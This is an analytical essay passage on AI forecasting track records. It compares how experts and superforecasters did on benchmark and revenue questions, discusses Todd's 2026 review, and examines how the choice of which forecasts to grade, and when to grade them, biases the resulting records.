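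The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of four AI questions, with log scores in brackets. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU tests general knowledge, and QuALITY tests comprehension of long texts.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% (1.54) | 9.3% (2.38) |
| MMLU score | 25% (1.39) | 7.2% (2.63) |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% (0.83) | 20.1% (1.60) |
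| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% (2.45) | 2.3% (3.77) |
| Mean log score | 1.55 | 2.60 |

The experts and the superforecasters both did badly, but the superforecasters did worse on every question. On the Olympiad question, the experts' probability was 3.7 times the superforecasters'. Multiplying the ratios for all four questions gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, which would be strong evidence if the questions were independent. If unexpectedly fast progress in language models alone produced all four results, the evidence is closer to what one question would provide, or about 3 to 1. The appropriate ratio is probably between these two figures.

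But across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found a statistically insignificant gap of only 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. So 38 questions were enough to separate the participants from the public, but not to rank the experts against the superforecasters.

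Forecasts about green technology are a useful check on the AI results, because the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields but were more accurate only on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million.

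Some evidence suggests that the superforecasters' error on AI was not limited to the tournament. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews contests that the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated benchmark progress by the widest margins. By the second year, machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. However, the contests overlapped with the tournament in time and both included the MATH benchmark, so the two results are not fully independent.

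In the tournament, the correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, so short-term accuracy didn't show whose views about the distant future to trust. This doesn't prove that skill is useless for long-term questions, because 38 questions measure each person's skill rather poorly, and poor measurement pushes any correlation towards zero. More questions resolve in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

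### Short and long timelines

People often treat a good year for AI as a victory for those with "short timelines", who expect machines to match human abilities soon. AI Digest allowed a direct test of this view by asking respondents to its 2025 survey when they expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

Respondents who expected this by 2030 made more aggressive benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but the two groups did about equally well. Epoch AI reports mean scores on the five AI benchmarks of −0.014 for the short-timeline group and +0.059 for the others (p = 0.39). Higher scores are better, and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2.

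Even a statistically significant difference would have been hard to interpret. The survey had hundreds of respondents, but they all answered the same five questions about the same year. A significance test can show whether the groups differed on those questions, but not whether they would differ in another year. If AI had improved slightly faster in 2025, the short-timeline group would probably have come out ahead. Epoch AI later corrected the OSWorld score in that direction.

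Forecasters with short and long AI timelines may not disagree about benchmarks. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, with Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades. Someone could expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still have long timelines if they think high scores are a poor guide to whether AI can do whole jobs. No number of benchmark questions would settle that disagreement, so the two sides would need to forecast something on which they differ, such as how much paid work AI does without help.

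### Todd's review of 2025 and 2026

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd compared many groups' forecasts with what had happened over the previous 18 months and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI. In his account, superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The table shows some of the forecasts behind this conclusion. LiveCodeBench Pro is a test of competitive programming.

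| Forecast | What had happened | Grade in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Todd: 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 | Too low |
| Most forecasters: AI assists with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 5.7% | Too low |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic have annualised revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July | Too low, unless revenue falls |
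| *AI 2027*: the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | About $65 billion, at Anthropic | Too low |
| Todd: leading AI companies have annualised revenue of $225 billion at the end of 2026 | Deadline not reached | Open |

Several of these came from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, a good source because it records answers in advance. Others were much looser. Todd also graded statements from his March 2025 article, though he says they weren't formal forecasts. He judged about three on track and three or four too slow.

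One of Todd's grades needs a small correction. He writes that most people expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and that it did so in April. But according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), only the public's median forecast was 3 hours. The experts' median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos scored 3 hours and 6 minutes, slightly below both. METR published that score on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. The best score when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, so most of the predicted gain had still happened with more than seven months of the year left, and Todd's general point holds.

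He also graded some forecasts before their deadlines, which biases the tally towards "underestimated" because the quantities are rising. A forecast of 23% was too low because the score has already reached 53%, but forecasts that were too high, possibly including Todd's own $225 billion, don't yet appear as errors. Waiting until January 2027 to score every question the panel answered with a 2025 or 2026 deadline would remove this problem and show whether the examples are typical.

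Two of the records covered earlier don't fit the pattern well. The AI Digest respondents' forecasts were far too low for revenue but close for most benchmarks, and AI Futures Project found that the world was moving more slowly than *AI 2027* predicted. Todd acknowledges this and still counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts. That is fair, but someone who relied on it would have expected faster progress overall than actually occurred.

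A more serious objection is that benchmarks overstate how useful AI is. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons inferred from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. For the *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios were 111 and 114. Naam argues that benchmarks select for tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong, and that real work is messier. If so, people could have underestimated test scores and overestimated usefulness in the same year.

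Naam's ratios depend on his method of inferring horizons, and he acknowledges the reply that Anthropic, which has published less data, might be well ahead of the other two companies. His objection also can't explain why revenue forecasts, which had nothing to do with benchmarks, were too low as well. But most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. The evidence therefore supports a narrower version of Todd's claim, that most people underestimated how fast test scores and sales would grow.

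A short track record shows little about who is the better forecaster. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would continue, and that he often forecast halfway between it and the slower trend. The faster trend continued. Forecasting the midpoint was sensible if the two were about equally likely, but it was bound to be wrong whichever trend held. Most of the errors in his review may come from that one uncertainty, so a long list of them is weak evidence of bad judgement.

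### Choosing what to grade, and when

AI Forecast Ledger leaves the opposite impression from Todd's review. By September 2026 it had settled five forecasts, and only one, about gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, had come true. The other four, which all predicted faster progress than occurred, were Hinton's claim about radiologists, Amodei's about code, Musk's about AI smarter than any human, and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

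Both records can be accurate. The ledger collects the "loudest" predictions, so it is more likely to include an executive's promise of a revolution within a year than a panel's median forecast of 3.4 hours. Some predictions also become famous because they failed. People still quote Hinton's remark about radiologists because hospitals kept training them.

The choice of which forecasts to grade can also change one person's reputation. According to Todd, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted in July 2025 the kind of progress in mathematics that AI made in 2026, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus would seem a hopeless forecaster to a grader who looked only at that exchange, and nearly perfect to one who looked only at his count for 2025. Schmidt benefits from selection too, because thousands of people make predictions and a search after the event will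 find someone who foresaw almost any outcome.

Forgotten predictions are harder to notice. State of AI Report says that most year-ahead commentary on AI "is never checked". In an invented example, a commentator makes 40 predictions and gets 20 right. The commentator reminds people of all 20 successes, but critics remember only five of the failures. People then see a record of 20 out of 25, or 80%, although the commentator did no better than a coin toss.

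The date of grading can bias a record even if the list is complete. In March 2026 Cotra revisited her forecast for end-of-year time horizons ten months early, because METR's very uncertain estimate for a new model was more than twice the previous record. She was right to update and to say so publicly. But people rarely post that a forecast still looks reasonable, so early reviews tend to appear just after a surprise.

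The same thing happens when a grader keeps checking a record and publishes as soon as the result looks significant. With one test at the 5% level, two equally good forecasters will appear to differ 5% of the time. With ten evenly spaced tests, at least one test will show a "significant" difference about 19% of the time.

On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and promised to review them at the start of every year until 2050. Because he fixed the list and the review dates in advance, he can't quietly drop a failed prediction or time a review to make his record look better.

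The court-case forecaster could do the same on a smaller scale. One prediction can't establish a record, and asking about each chatbot separately would add little, because the results would probably be highly correlated. A better plan is a list with a rule like this one, in which all the details are invented:

On 1 January 2027 the forecaster publishes 20 predictions for the year about AI in law, medicine, programming and other fields, each with a probability. Faster progress than expected would hurt the forecaster's score on about half of them and help it on the rest. The forecaster publishes the grades for all 20 on 1 June 2028, including any annulments, and starts a new list every January.
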